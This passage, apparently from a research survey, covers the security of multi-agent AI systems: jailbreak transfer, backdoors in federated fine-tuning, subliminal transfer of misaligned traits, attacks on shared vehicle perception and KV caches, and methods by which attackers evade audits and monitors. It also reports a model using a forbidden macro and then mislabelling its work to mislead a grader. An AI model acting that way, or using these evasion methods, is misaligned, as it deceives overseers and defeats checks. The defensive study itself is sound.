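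*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, also reports that models from the same provider tend to have similar weaknesses.

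The cause may lie in how models represent text. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how often two models' representations placed the same harmless prompts close together. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all pairs of models with very similar representations, and between some dissimilar pairs.

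They then trained one model on a second model's answers to harmless questions. The two models' representations became more similar, and jailbreaks developed on the first model worked better on the second. An attacker could use this method to build a stand-in for a model whose weights are secret. Developers who train their own models on a leading model's answers may also make them share more of its weaknesses.

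### Poisoned updates

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues name a poisoned model update as one event that could endanger a whole multi-agent system. Most of the evidence comes from federated learning, in which participants train a common model without sharing their data. A server sends everyone the current model. Each participant trains it on private data and returns the new weights $\theta_i$, or only a new adapter, and the server combines them:

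$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i = 1.$$

With equal weights $\alpha_i$, this is an ordinary average. Everyone then receives the new model, and the process repeats. Agents at different companies could learn from one another's work this way, but a flaw in the combined update would reach them all.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that a single participant could replace the shared model with a backdoored one that was equally accurate at its normal task. As with the backdoored mappers described earlier, the hidden behaviour appears only on inputs the attacker chose. The early experiments, on image recognition and word prediction, also revealed a conflict between privacy and security, because cryptography that hides each participant's update from the server prevents anyone from inspecting it.

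A backdoor can also enter without a malicious participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten honest participants train adapters for 7-billion-parameter language models on data that an outsider had partly poisoned. When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread across all the participants, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output at least 92% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. With 2% poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

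Pooling diluted poison from a single source. When only one of the ten participants had poisoned data, at the same 10% concentration, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with more than 60% when four did. The greater danger is therefore a source that many participants use, such as a popular public dataset.

### Why honest differences make poison hard to filter

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Suppose four honest participants propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker proposes 100. The average is 20.8, but the median is 1.1, so using the median means the attacker barely changes the result.

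This works because the honest participants nearly agree. But if four clinics with different patients propose −6, 0, 3 and 8, an attacker who proposes 7 does not stand out. A rule that discards the highest and lowest values would remove two honest clinics and keep the attacker.

No rule can fully avoid this problem. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves this by constructing two optimization problems that have different correct solutions but for which a robust rule can produce the same combined result. ("Byzantine" participants may behave in any way, including maliciously.) The method then cannot distinguish the two problems, so it must be wrong on at least one.

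*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a limit on the share of malicious participants, $f/n$, that any method can tolerate:

$$\frac{f}{n} \le \frac{1}{B^2+2}.$$

Here $B$ measures how much honest participants' proposed changes differ from their average, relative to the size of that average. The limit is one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$, and one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), each of ten honest participants had images from only one class, and training broke down before a quarter of all participants were malicious.

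One remedy, called bucketing, averages small groups of updates before applying the robust rule. Averaging makes honest contributions look more alike, but one malicious update can corrupt its whole group. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that groups of two can reduce the tolerable share of attackers from 50% to 25%.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for participants whose updates are too similar. Honest participants' updates vary because they train on different data, while attackers who want the same backdoor push the model in a similar direction. FedGraph links participants with similar updates, describes each one by its position in the resulting network, and excludes those that do not fit the majority's pattern.

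In tests of the FedGraph defence, up to four of ten participants were malicious. Without a defence, one kind of backdoor made Llama 2 7B produce negative responses to 44% to 92% of prompts containing the trigger. The rate was still 49% to 94% with two earlier filters, but zero with FedGraph. FedGraph was less effective in other tests, where one jailbreak backdoor still succeeded 21% of the time. Attackers who knew about FedGraph might also try to evade it by making their updates differ from one another.

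FedGraph relies on most participants being clean. Zhao and colleagues found that two other filters worked while fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data and failed when most did. The server also has to be trustworthy because it can plant a backdoor itself, as *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) demonstrates.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Agents may also influence one another's weights by training on one another's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

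1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) recounts that student models trained on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned too. Filtering the content does not reliably prevent this, because no individual example needs to look harmful.

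Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. According to their theory, starting from the same weights matters because training on the teacher's output then moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's own weights, whatever the output is about.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that most of the effect comes from one direction in the model's hidden states. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's states in that direction, and training on the numbers the teacher generates teaches the student a similar shift. Different models represent concepts differently, so training a different model on those numbers transfers little of the shift.

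Later studies differ on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Much of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which fits Loos and Eberle's finding that light fine-tuning stores behaviour at positions common to all the training examples.

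In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models without a common start. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much the preference typically rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in probability |
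|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits therefore transfer much more strongly between models with a common starting point, but they can also transfer without one. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the traits were mainly animal preferences. The strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also made the student worse at language.

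Removing the teacher's text from the training data may not be enough either. Askin and colleagues had students write their own responses while a misaligned teacher only supplied the probability it assigned to each token. The students became even more misaligned than when they trained on the teacher's text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often increase too, sometimes by more than the teacher's own trait, so a test for one trait could miss the change.

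The risk to a population of agents is greatest if copies of one model regularly train on one another's output. These experiments used thousands of examples from a single teacher, and none tested whether a trait would keep spreading through a large population.

### When diversity is worth its cost

Whether mixing models improves security depends partly on how many agents an attacker needs to fool. Mixing helps when sensitive actions require several agents to agree, because different models are harder to fool at once, but it gives the attacker weaker targets when any single agent can do serious damage. In the prompt injection competition, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, a company that replaced half its Opus agents with Gemini agents would raise an attacker's average chance of success per attempt from 0.5%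 to 4.5%.

Diversity can also come from giving copies of one model different roles. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. They did not test whether the roles made the copies less likely to fall for the same attack. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that operators who mix models should choose them by how their errors overlap as well as by their individual scores.

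Every added model also needs its own safety tests, monitoring and fixes. With one shared model, a developer can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every agent. Askin and colleagues repaired misaligned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on good examples from a single type of task. Almost any type reduced the models' misaligned answers to near zero, even if the misalignment had come from a different type of task.

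However, a faulty or malicious update would reach every agent as quickly as a good one. An operator can limit that danger by updating a small group first, but the remaining agents then keep the old flaw longer.

A cheaper arrangement is to run most agents on one well-secured model and use a different model to check their most sensitive actions. The operator has only two models to maintain, and the checker is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. The check would offer less protection against a determined attacker, because attacks that defeat a strong model often work on others too.

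## Vehicles and robots that share neural features

Researchers had vehicles exchanging learned representations years before language models exchanged caches. A car's sensors cannot see through a parked truck or around a corner, but a nearby car may have a clear view. In collaborative perception, vehicles share what they sense, and each combines the messages it receives with its own view. Many of these systems send neural feature maps, so researchers have already measured how much harm a false representation can do and studied how a receiver might detect it.

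### Three things a vehicle can send

A system that shares features typically works in cycles of about 100 milliseconds:

1. Each vehicle scans its surroundings, usually with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.
2. A neural network turns the scan into a feature map, a grid over the road as seen from above, with a list of numbers for each cell.
3. The vehicle broadcasts this map with its own position and the time of the scan.
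4. The receiver aligns the incoming maps with its own and fuses them, for example by averaging each cell.
5. A second network reads the fused map and draws boxes around the objects it detects.

Vehicles can instead send raw scans, which take the most bandwidth, or only a list of detected objects, which takes the least but loses detail. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on all three designs in simulated traffic with three to five vehicles, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to add a fake vehicle at a chosen spot or hide a real one. The table shows success rates over 300 scenarios for each goal. Any overlap between a detected box and the chosen spot counted as a successful fake.

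| What vehicles share | Adds a fake vehicle | Hides a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share lists of detected objects, an attacker can report a car that does not exist. Trying to hide a real car almost always fails, because an honest vehicle's report of it stays on the list. Fusing feature maps removes that protection, because the attacker's values can cancel out evidence from honest vehicles. A receiver can also check whether raw lidar scans are physically plausible, but feature values have no obvious physical meaning to check. Attacking features requires the model's weights, which every participant running the same model has.

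### How much one dishonest sender can do

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack on shared feature maps. Calculated changes of at most 0.1 to each number in the attacker's map harmed the receiver's detection, while random changes of the same size did not. The table shows the receiver's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed and false detections. The vehicle counts include the receiver and the attackers, which coordinated their changes.

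| Vehicles | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | | |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

Honest messages dilute a false one, so a single attacker does less damage in a larger group. When half of the vehicles were malicious, the score rose from 7.6 with two vehicles to 35.1 with six, so larger groups in this small range were no worse off for the same share of attackers. Two attackers among six vehicles did more damage when they coordinated, lowering the score to 54.5 rather than 64.0.

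How the receiver fuses maps also affects how well it resists attacks. With one attacker among six vehicles, simple averaging scored 41.8, while a network that used medians scored 86.3. The median works for the same reason as in robust aggregation of weight updates, and it lowered the score by about two points when nobody attacked. Training the network on attacked messages worked even better, but only against attacks like those in training. A network trained against one attacker among four vehicles scored 90.0 with one attacker and 75.3 with three.

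### Checking messages against the receiver's own view

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, a defence that works without prior knowledge of the attack. The receiver first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then picks a few other vehicles at random, detects objects again with their maps added, and compares the two results. Honest partners should add some objects but leave most of the scene as it was. If the results differ too much, the receiver assumes the group contains an attacker and tries another group.

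If a share $\eta$ of the other vehicles is malicious, a random group of $s$ vehicles is honest with probability $(1-\eta)^s$. To find an honest group with probability $p$, the receiver needs at most

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]} \right\rceil$$

attempts. With 20% of vehicles malicious and $p$ = 0.99, it needs 7 attempts to find three honest partners, 41 to find ten and 398 to find twenty. The cost depends on how many partners the receiver wants, so it can stay low in a large crowd if the receiver settles for a few.

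The formula overestimates the chance of picking an honest group when there are few vehicles, because it treats each pick as independent. If one of five other vehicles is malicious, a random group of four is honest 20% of the time, but the formula gives 41%. In that test, the receiver found an honest group within the predicted nine attempts in 89% of frames instead of 99%.

In a simulated scene with one malicious vehicle among five potential partners, average precision was 39.7 without a defence and 77.3 with the ROBOSAC defence looking for three partners. A receiver that ignored all its partners scored 63.5, so sharing without a defence was worse than not sharing.

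ROBOSAC can also work when most of the other vehicles are malicious. When four of the five others were malicious, the receiver found the honest one after 4.7 attempts on average. The receiver relies on its own sensors and needs only one honest partner, whereas a majority vote would have failed.

Time is a tighter limit. On a fast graphics card, the receiver's own detection took 17 milliseconds and each attempt took 27, so a 200-millisecond cycle allows about seven attempts and a 100-millisecond cycle allows three. With three attempts, the receiver found three honest partners in 77% of frames. A receiver with fixed partners can stop checking once it has identified the honest ones, but on a road the partners keep changing.

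An attacker might also fool the receiver's own sensors, for instance with lasers. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the previous frame as the reference, since a scene changes little in a fraction of a second. Detections in consecutive honest frames had a similarity of about 0.8, while attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3. In each frame, the method splits the vehicles into two groups, tests both and records which vehicles were in a group that passed. It assumes that the first frame is correct and that the attackers stay the same.

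With five vehicles, this took an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and the usual number of checks does not grow with the fleet. However, identifying the attackers takes longer. A random group avoids all $k$ attackers with a probability of about $2^{-k}$, so honest vehicles wait longer to pass a test as $k$ grows. The method needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames per second, that is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds, and two cars travelling in opposite directions may be out of range by then.

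### What physical evidence can and cannot catch

These checks look for large changes in the detected objects. Li and colleagues warned that subtler attacks might get past them, though they knew of none at the time. Later attacks evade the checks by placing errors where the receiver can't see or by moving real objects slightly.

A vehicle benefits most from other vehicles' messages when they describe places it cannot see, but it cannot check those descriptions. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "verification asymmetry". Its attacks mostly preserve what the receiver can confirm and put errors elsewhere. In the main tests, across three datasets, they passed ROBOSAC and a similar check 82% to 100% of the time. The fastest version took 40 to 56 milliseconds per message. It needed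 no access to the receiver's model, but it relied on seeing what other vehicles broadcast. With only the attacker's own observations and the vehicles' positions, its rate of passing one check fell from 98% to 37%.

A third vehicle may be able to see the hidden area. Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose a defence in which vehicles also broadcast occupancy maps, which mark each area as free, occupied or unknown. The same spot cannot be both free and occupied, so if two maps contradict each other, one of the vehicles is mistaken or lying. The receiver also checks that no detected object stands in an area marked free and that every obstacle on the road has a matching detection. In simulation, the defence caught 81% to 84% of the main attacks according to the paper's detailed results, although its summary gives 91.5%.

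The check works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the spot. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the receiver. Each map takes up about 10 kilobytes, and the check takes 92 milliseconds in total, nearly a full cycle. If 50 vehicles in radio range each sent ten maps a second, the maps would add about 5 megabytes per second to the traffic.

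Small shifts can evade this check too. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) made a real car appear up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. The false and true positions overlap, so the occupancy maps hardly conflict, but over several frames the car seems to drift into the receiver's lane. In simulated driving, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. The reverse attack, which makes an approaching car seem to move away, increased the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 cases.

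Existing defences caught at most about 13% of these gradual attacks. Comparing whole feature maps fails because the attack changes less than 0.3% of the map. Comparing only the area around each object that could affect the receiver's driving caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulation and about half on real recordings, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

Lin and colleagues also built a defence that keeps a trust score for each sender and tracks objects over time, since real cars do not appear from nowhere or jump sideways. It rejected 95% to 100% of their attackers but accepted only about 70% of honest senders. If 1% of senders were malicious, the receiver would reject about 30 honest senders for every attacker. Average precision still recovered to 0.88 in the main simulation, compared with 0.89 if the receiver had excluded only the attacker, probably because the remaining vehicles detected much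 of the same scene. On a quiet road, a rejected car might be the only one that can detect a hazard. The defence might also miss a gradual shift in an object's position, because it resembles ordinary motion.

All these checks rely on a shared physical scene, which lets the receiver compare a message with its own sensor data, other vehicles' views and the way objects move. A language agent that receives an altered cache often has no similar way to check it, because its teammates may have read different documents. Some tasks provide an outside test, such as when a coding agent runs the program it has received.

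### Fleets with different models

Vehicles from different manufacturers may use different sensors and networks, so some systems translate feature maps between them, much as a mapper translates a KV cache. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network in advance to produce harmful changes to these maps. The network takes about 2 milliseconds per frame and does not need to query the receiver's model. It lowered average precision from 0.899 to 0.063 in one translation system and from 0.866 to 0.200 in another. A third system, which restricts messages to entries from a shared codebook, still scored 0.709, or 0.646 when the attacker could make larger changes. Limiting what a sender can express seems to limit the damage, although the attacker in these tests had trained on the same kind of translation system as the receiver's.

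Translating features between different models can also preserve false information. Zhang, Zhang and Mao developed their attack on one model and used it against a receiver with a different one. The attack shifted the target car's perceived position as intended in 87.5% of cases, because the translation layer accurately passed on the false position.

### Signals that agents learn for themselves

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward, and some also learn their own signals. One agent's network outputs a list of numbers, another's takes it as input, and training adjusts both networks together. Unlike vehicles' feature maps, which describe a road, these signals mean whatever helped the team during training. If every sender was honest then, the receivers learned to rely on the signals but not to detect false ones. One dishonest sender may therefore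 be able to mislead the whole team, and a person reading the signals could easily miss the deception.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) notes that training against attackers helps in experiments but gives no guarantee. An earlier defence is designed to detect and reconstruct one false message, but it must be trained on examples that include the correct messages.

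A certified defence guarantees a result whatever the dishonest senders transmit, as long as there are few enough of them. An agent can get such a guarantee by voting over small sets of messages. Suppose it receives nine messages, chooses an action from each of the 36 possible pairs, and acts only if more than half of the pairs agree. Two dishonest senders affect 15 pairs, so at least one pair without a dishonest message must agree with the winning action. Three affect 21 pairs, which is more than half, so the guarantee fails. Choosing from single messages would tolerate four dishonest senders but give the agent less information for each choice.

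Even with this guarantee, the action may be poor, because honest messages may be incomplete. The 2022 paper also assumes that the agents have already learned their signals, so it does not address how to learn them safely when a teammate is dishonest.

### Road tests and vehicle standards

Companies have run road trials of vehicle communication in several countries, but the attack studies mostly use simulations and recordings. Zhang, Jin and colleagues drove three cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and then applied their attacks to the recorded data. In one scenario, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching car, and Apollo reported a collision. The occupancy check raised a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. None of these studies attacked cars that were sharing features in live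 traffic, and most tested groups of seven vehicles or fewer.

The main standards for sharing perception between vehicles are the ETSI Collective Perception Service in Europe and SAE J3224 in the United States. Both define messages that describe detected objects, not neural feature maps. With these messages, it is hard for an attacker to hide a car that an honest vehicle has reported, but still easy to add fake cars.

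As with signed caches, digital signatures do not stop a dishonest participant. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) argues that systems should treat consistency checks between vehicles as a core requirement. One reason to do this even when vehicles share object lists instead of features is that the lists can include fake cars.

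## Text messages and internal states compared

Three of the risks described so far come from sharing internal states. An attacker can alter a cache without changing the accompanying text. The recipient of a cache can recover private input that the sender never wrote down. And a safety-trained model may refuse less often when it continues from another model's cache, because it never processes the request itself. Prompt injection, infections that spread between agents, and flaws common to many copies of a model also affect agents that exchange only text.

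| Risk | With text messages | With internal states | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Yes | Yes, and a handoff can bypass the receiver's defence | Strong for text; one study for handoffs |
| Hidden alteration | Not in the message itself, but possible in caches that a server reuses | Yes | Strong for small open models |
| Leakage of input the sender did not write | Limited to what a reader can infer or an attacker can time | Yes | Strong if the attacker has the right weights or a mapped cache |
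| Loss of refusals | Partly: agents may continue harmful work they would not start | Yes, even without an attacker | Moderate: mainly one detailed study of three model pairs |
| Spread from agent to agent | Yes | Plausible | Strong for text in experiments; untested for caches |
| Shared flaws | Yes, if agents run the same or similar models | Yes, and sharing caches without a mapper requires nearly identical models | Strong for common errors; weak for large populations |
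| Difficulty of investigating afterwards | Moderate: the record is readable but can be huge and incomplete | High: investigators need stored caches and a decoder | One large incident for text; only laboratory tests for decoders |

Agents that switch to text messages no longer share a cache with each other, but each agent's server may still reuse caches internally. The poisoned passages and incomplete rollbacks described earlier can therefore affect agents that exchange only text.

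### The same team attacked in both forms

Two studies each attacked text and latent versions of the same team. In one, Wang, Huang and colleagues ran their four-agent team on GSM8K in both forms. In the text version, changing an agent's role instructions did more damage than injecting text into messages between agents. Role instructions affect everything an agent does, while later agents can reinterpret or correct a bad message. Injections just before the final agent did the most harm, because little correction was possible by then.

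In the latent version, altering the caches passed between agents did more damage than altering the hidden states inside them, probably because a cache enters the receiver's computation without the receiver first interpreting it as a message. A latent team therefore most needs to protect these caches, whereas a text team most needs to protect its instructions. The comparison does not show which team is easier to attack overall, because the attacks work in different ways.

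Latent teams are vulnerable to text attacks as well as to changes in their handoffs. When the researchers put a false reference answer in one agent's prompt, the latent team's accuracy fell from 87.0% to between 21.3% and 35.0%, depending on the agent. This did more damage than the PCA changes to the team's handoffs, but less than the RePS changes.

Brito and Baquero made the second comparison with their team of specialists and a coordinator. The table shows how many of 65 questions each version answered exactly right when one specialist was compromised. The text attacks are only rough analogues, because no change to a sentence corresponds to multiplying a state by eight.

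| Attack | Latent team | Text team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 15 |
| Specialist argues for a false answer | 15 | 21 |
| State replaced with random numbers | 0 | 19 |
| State multiplied by eight | 0 | 20 |
| State's sign reversed | 23 | 18 |

The text team scored higher under every attack than without one. A dishonest specialist should not help, so chance or changes in wording probably explain the increase. The text results show only that these attacks did no visible harm. The latent team's two scores of zero are much clearer evidence of harm, although the damage depended on the model. With Qwen3-8B, random numbers reduced the latent team's score from 0.415 to 0.200, while multiplying by eight still reduced it to zero.

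An attacker who can only block a specialist's contribution might do similar damage to either team. Removing one specialist could turn 7 of the text team's 16 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 10 of 21 for the latent team.

### Turning internal states into words

Operators can search and filter a text log directly, but they need a decoder to read a cache. Keeping caches for later investigation also takes a lot of storage. Brito and Baquero measured 279 MB per question, so 100,000 questions a day would produce about 28 terabytes daily.

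The simplest decoder is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property of a model's internal state, such as whether a certain fact is present. Other decoders produce words. The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the most likely tokens. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, which researchers insert into the trained model's prompt in place of ordinary tokens. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the answers don't show how certain the model is.

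A newer method does not need example questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together at Anthropic. The first writes a description $z$ of a hidden state $h$, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training minimises the average error

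$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt state. The descriptions preserved enough information to explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the states. They also helped an auditing agent discover why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, without access to that model's training data.

The descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that was not in the passage. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

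A decoder can also answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested decoders on facts such as a country's currency. Given hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, a trained decoder was right 64% of the time on average, as was an ordinary copy of the model given only the input text. Decoders often supplied facts that they had learned but the target model had not.

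Li and colleagues wanted to learn what a model adds to its input, so a decoder that mostly recovers the input disappointed them. The same decoder might be useful to a cache auditor, who wants to know what the sender read. Its invented answers would still be a problem. So would populations that mix different models, since a decoder built on Ministral was right at most 20% of the time in any category when it read Llama's states.

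### Can a decoder serve as an audit tool?

Auditors often need to tell similar possibilities apart, such as a cache that confirms an appointment and one that cancels it. Denamganaï (2026) tested this ability in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using 189 real conversations and two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. A monitor had to pick a true account of each conversation from a set that included false versions with one or two details changed. The score was 0% if the evidence helped no more than shuffled evidence would, and 100% if the monitor always ranked the true account first.

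A language model monitor scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the decoder's descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. For Qwen, monitors did much better at identifying which conversation a description came from, scoring 58% to 74%. Such decoders may therefore help an investigator find the relevant cache, but not establish exactly what it contained. Each description came from a single hidden state, and a decoder that read a whole cache might do better.

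Denamganaï also proves that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate description. If the first model always writes "cancel" for "confirm" and the second always reverses the swap, the second rebuilds the state perfectly, but the description misleads a person who reads it.

Narrower questions give better results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built an audit for caches passed between two Qwen3-4B agents. The sender read private facts, published a short statement and sent its cache. The audit then worked in three steps:

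1. It compressed keys and values from four layers into a smaller set of numbers.
2. A small trained reader used those numbers to answer 16 factual questions.
3. The system compared the answers with what the public statement implied, and raised an alarm if they disagreed too much.

The audit caught 93.1% of cases in which the researchers had replaced a cache with one containing a different fact, with false alarms on about 5% of honest caches. With false alarms on about 1%, it caught 83.9%. Checking only the text caught none, and checking the size of the keys and values caught 6.5% at the higher false alarm rate. A simpler probe that used attention did better than the audit's new reader, catching 97.9% at the higher false alarm rate and 92.8% at the lower.

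Even so, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If attackers replaced one cache in 1,000, the stricter setting would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection. The messages were also synthetic, and the auditors knew which facts to ask about. They could miss an unexpected instruction if it didn't affect any of the 16 answers.

Attackers who know the audit can evade it more directly. If $f$ is the compression in the first step, $m$ the cache and $\delta$ a change that the compression discards, then

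$$f(m+\delta) = f(m),$$

and the audit cannot detect the change. The compression discards most of the cache, so an attacker has many such changes to choose from. With access to the weights, changes of at most 1% of the cache's size both produced the attacker's answer and passed the audit in 70.6% of cases. The rate was 96.5% for a receiver that relied more heavily on the cache. Reading the receiver's internal state as well as the message would be a natural improvement, but attackers evaded audits of the receiver's state at least 64% of the time in the main tests.

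The audit also creates a privacy risk. The auditor recovered private values with 99.3% accuracy, so anyone who controls it can read what the sender kept out of its statement. An operator would have to protect the auditor as carefully as the private data.

Decoders are therefore promising for spotting accidental errors and careless attacks, and for giving investigators leads, but they cannot yet show that a cache is safe.

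### How much does a text log reveal?

Defenders of latent communication can reply that text is not a full record of what a model computes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give strong evidence for this. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, their decoder found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned this. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a stored set of commands) despite an instruction not to, then added a label saying it had used none. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model intended the label to mislead a grader.

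A text log may not show why an agent acted. But if agents exchange only text and the operator records all of it, the log contains everything the agents sent each other. When they exchange caches, the text omits part of the communication as well as the reasoning behind it. Operators can also use decoders on the internal states of agents that communicate in text, so the usefulness of decoders is not a reason to replace text.

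Even a complete log may not be fully understandable, since agents can hide coded messages in it, as noted earlier.

Another reply is that altering a cache usually requires access inside the system, such as control of a server or of a debugging tool that exposes internal states. An outsider will usually find it easier to plant text on a web page, so most operators should address prompt injection first.

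This reply is weaker when agents belong to different companies. The sender computes the cache, so a dishonest sender can make it harmful without breaking into anything. Some attacks on reused caches need only an ordinary user account. Refusals can also weaken after a handoff even without an attack.

### Compact and hybrid channels

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of 18 methods, finds no general advantage for latent channels over text. Latent channels make the most sense when agents run compatible models and when transferring the state takes fewer resources than the computation it replaces. The review also describes hybrid protocols, which combine text and internal states, as promising for agents that do not fully trust each other, so developers may not need to choose between full caches and text.

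Compact channels send only part of the cache. One method described in *KVMARK* keeps 10% to 20% of the token positions, and KITE sends a single layer, with accuracy close to that of text in most settings. Brito and Baquero's compact messages, which included single vectors and short caches, carried useful information but did not consistently match text.

A smaller message takes less space to store and less work to check, but it can still carry a hidden change. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested a channel that compressed each message into one vector. Altering the planner's vector reduced accuracy from about 96% to 66%, while altering either of the later two reduced it by only 3 or 7 percentage points. Compact messages can also leak private data. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) mentions a design in which hospitals keep patient records local and their agents exchange compact cache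 blocks, with leakage as a stated concern. The reconstruction attacks showed that a single layer can be enough to recover the text.

A hybrid system can instead limit where internal states go. Agents on the clinic's own servers could share caches, while an outside booking agent would receive only the text "Tuesday at 10". The outside agent would have no cache from which to recover the diagnosis, and a filter could check everything sent to it. The clinic would keep the speed advantage for its internal work, but a compromised agent there could still send other agents a harmful cache.

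The benefit also needs testing before an operator accepts that risk. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues that a team's overall score does not show whether the receiver uses the content of a latent message. One test is to replace the message with one from another task. Brito and Baquero did this with one specialist's latent steps, and the team's score did not fall. Those steps seem to have contributed little to the answers, yet the most damaging attacks altered this part of the cache. If further tests confirmed that the steps contribute little, the developers could leave them out and send only the cached evidence.

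## Testing and securing a deployment as it grows

An operator that lets agents share caches has to secure the whole population as well as each agent. Suppose a firm runs 500 coding agents, all copies of one open model, with 20 agents on each of 25 projects. Each agent completes about 20 runs a day, or about 10,000 across the firm. The agents currently exchange text. To save computing time, the firm wants to let an agent load the KV cache of a document that another agent has read, or continue a half-finished job from another agent's cache.

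The firm would first map the system, then limit each agent's access and decide which links may carry caches. It would then test the assembled system and expand it in stages, with monitoring and a recovery plan in place from the start.

### Mapping agents, channels and stores

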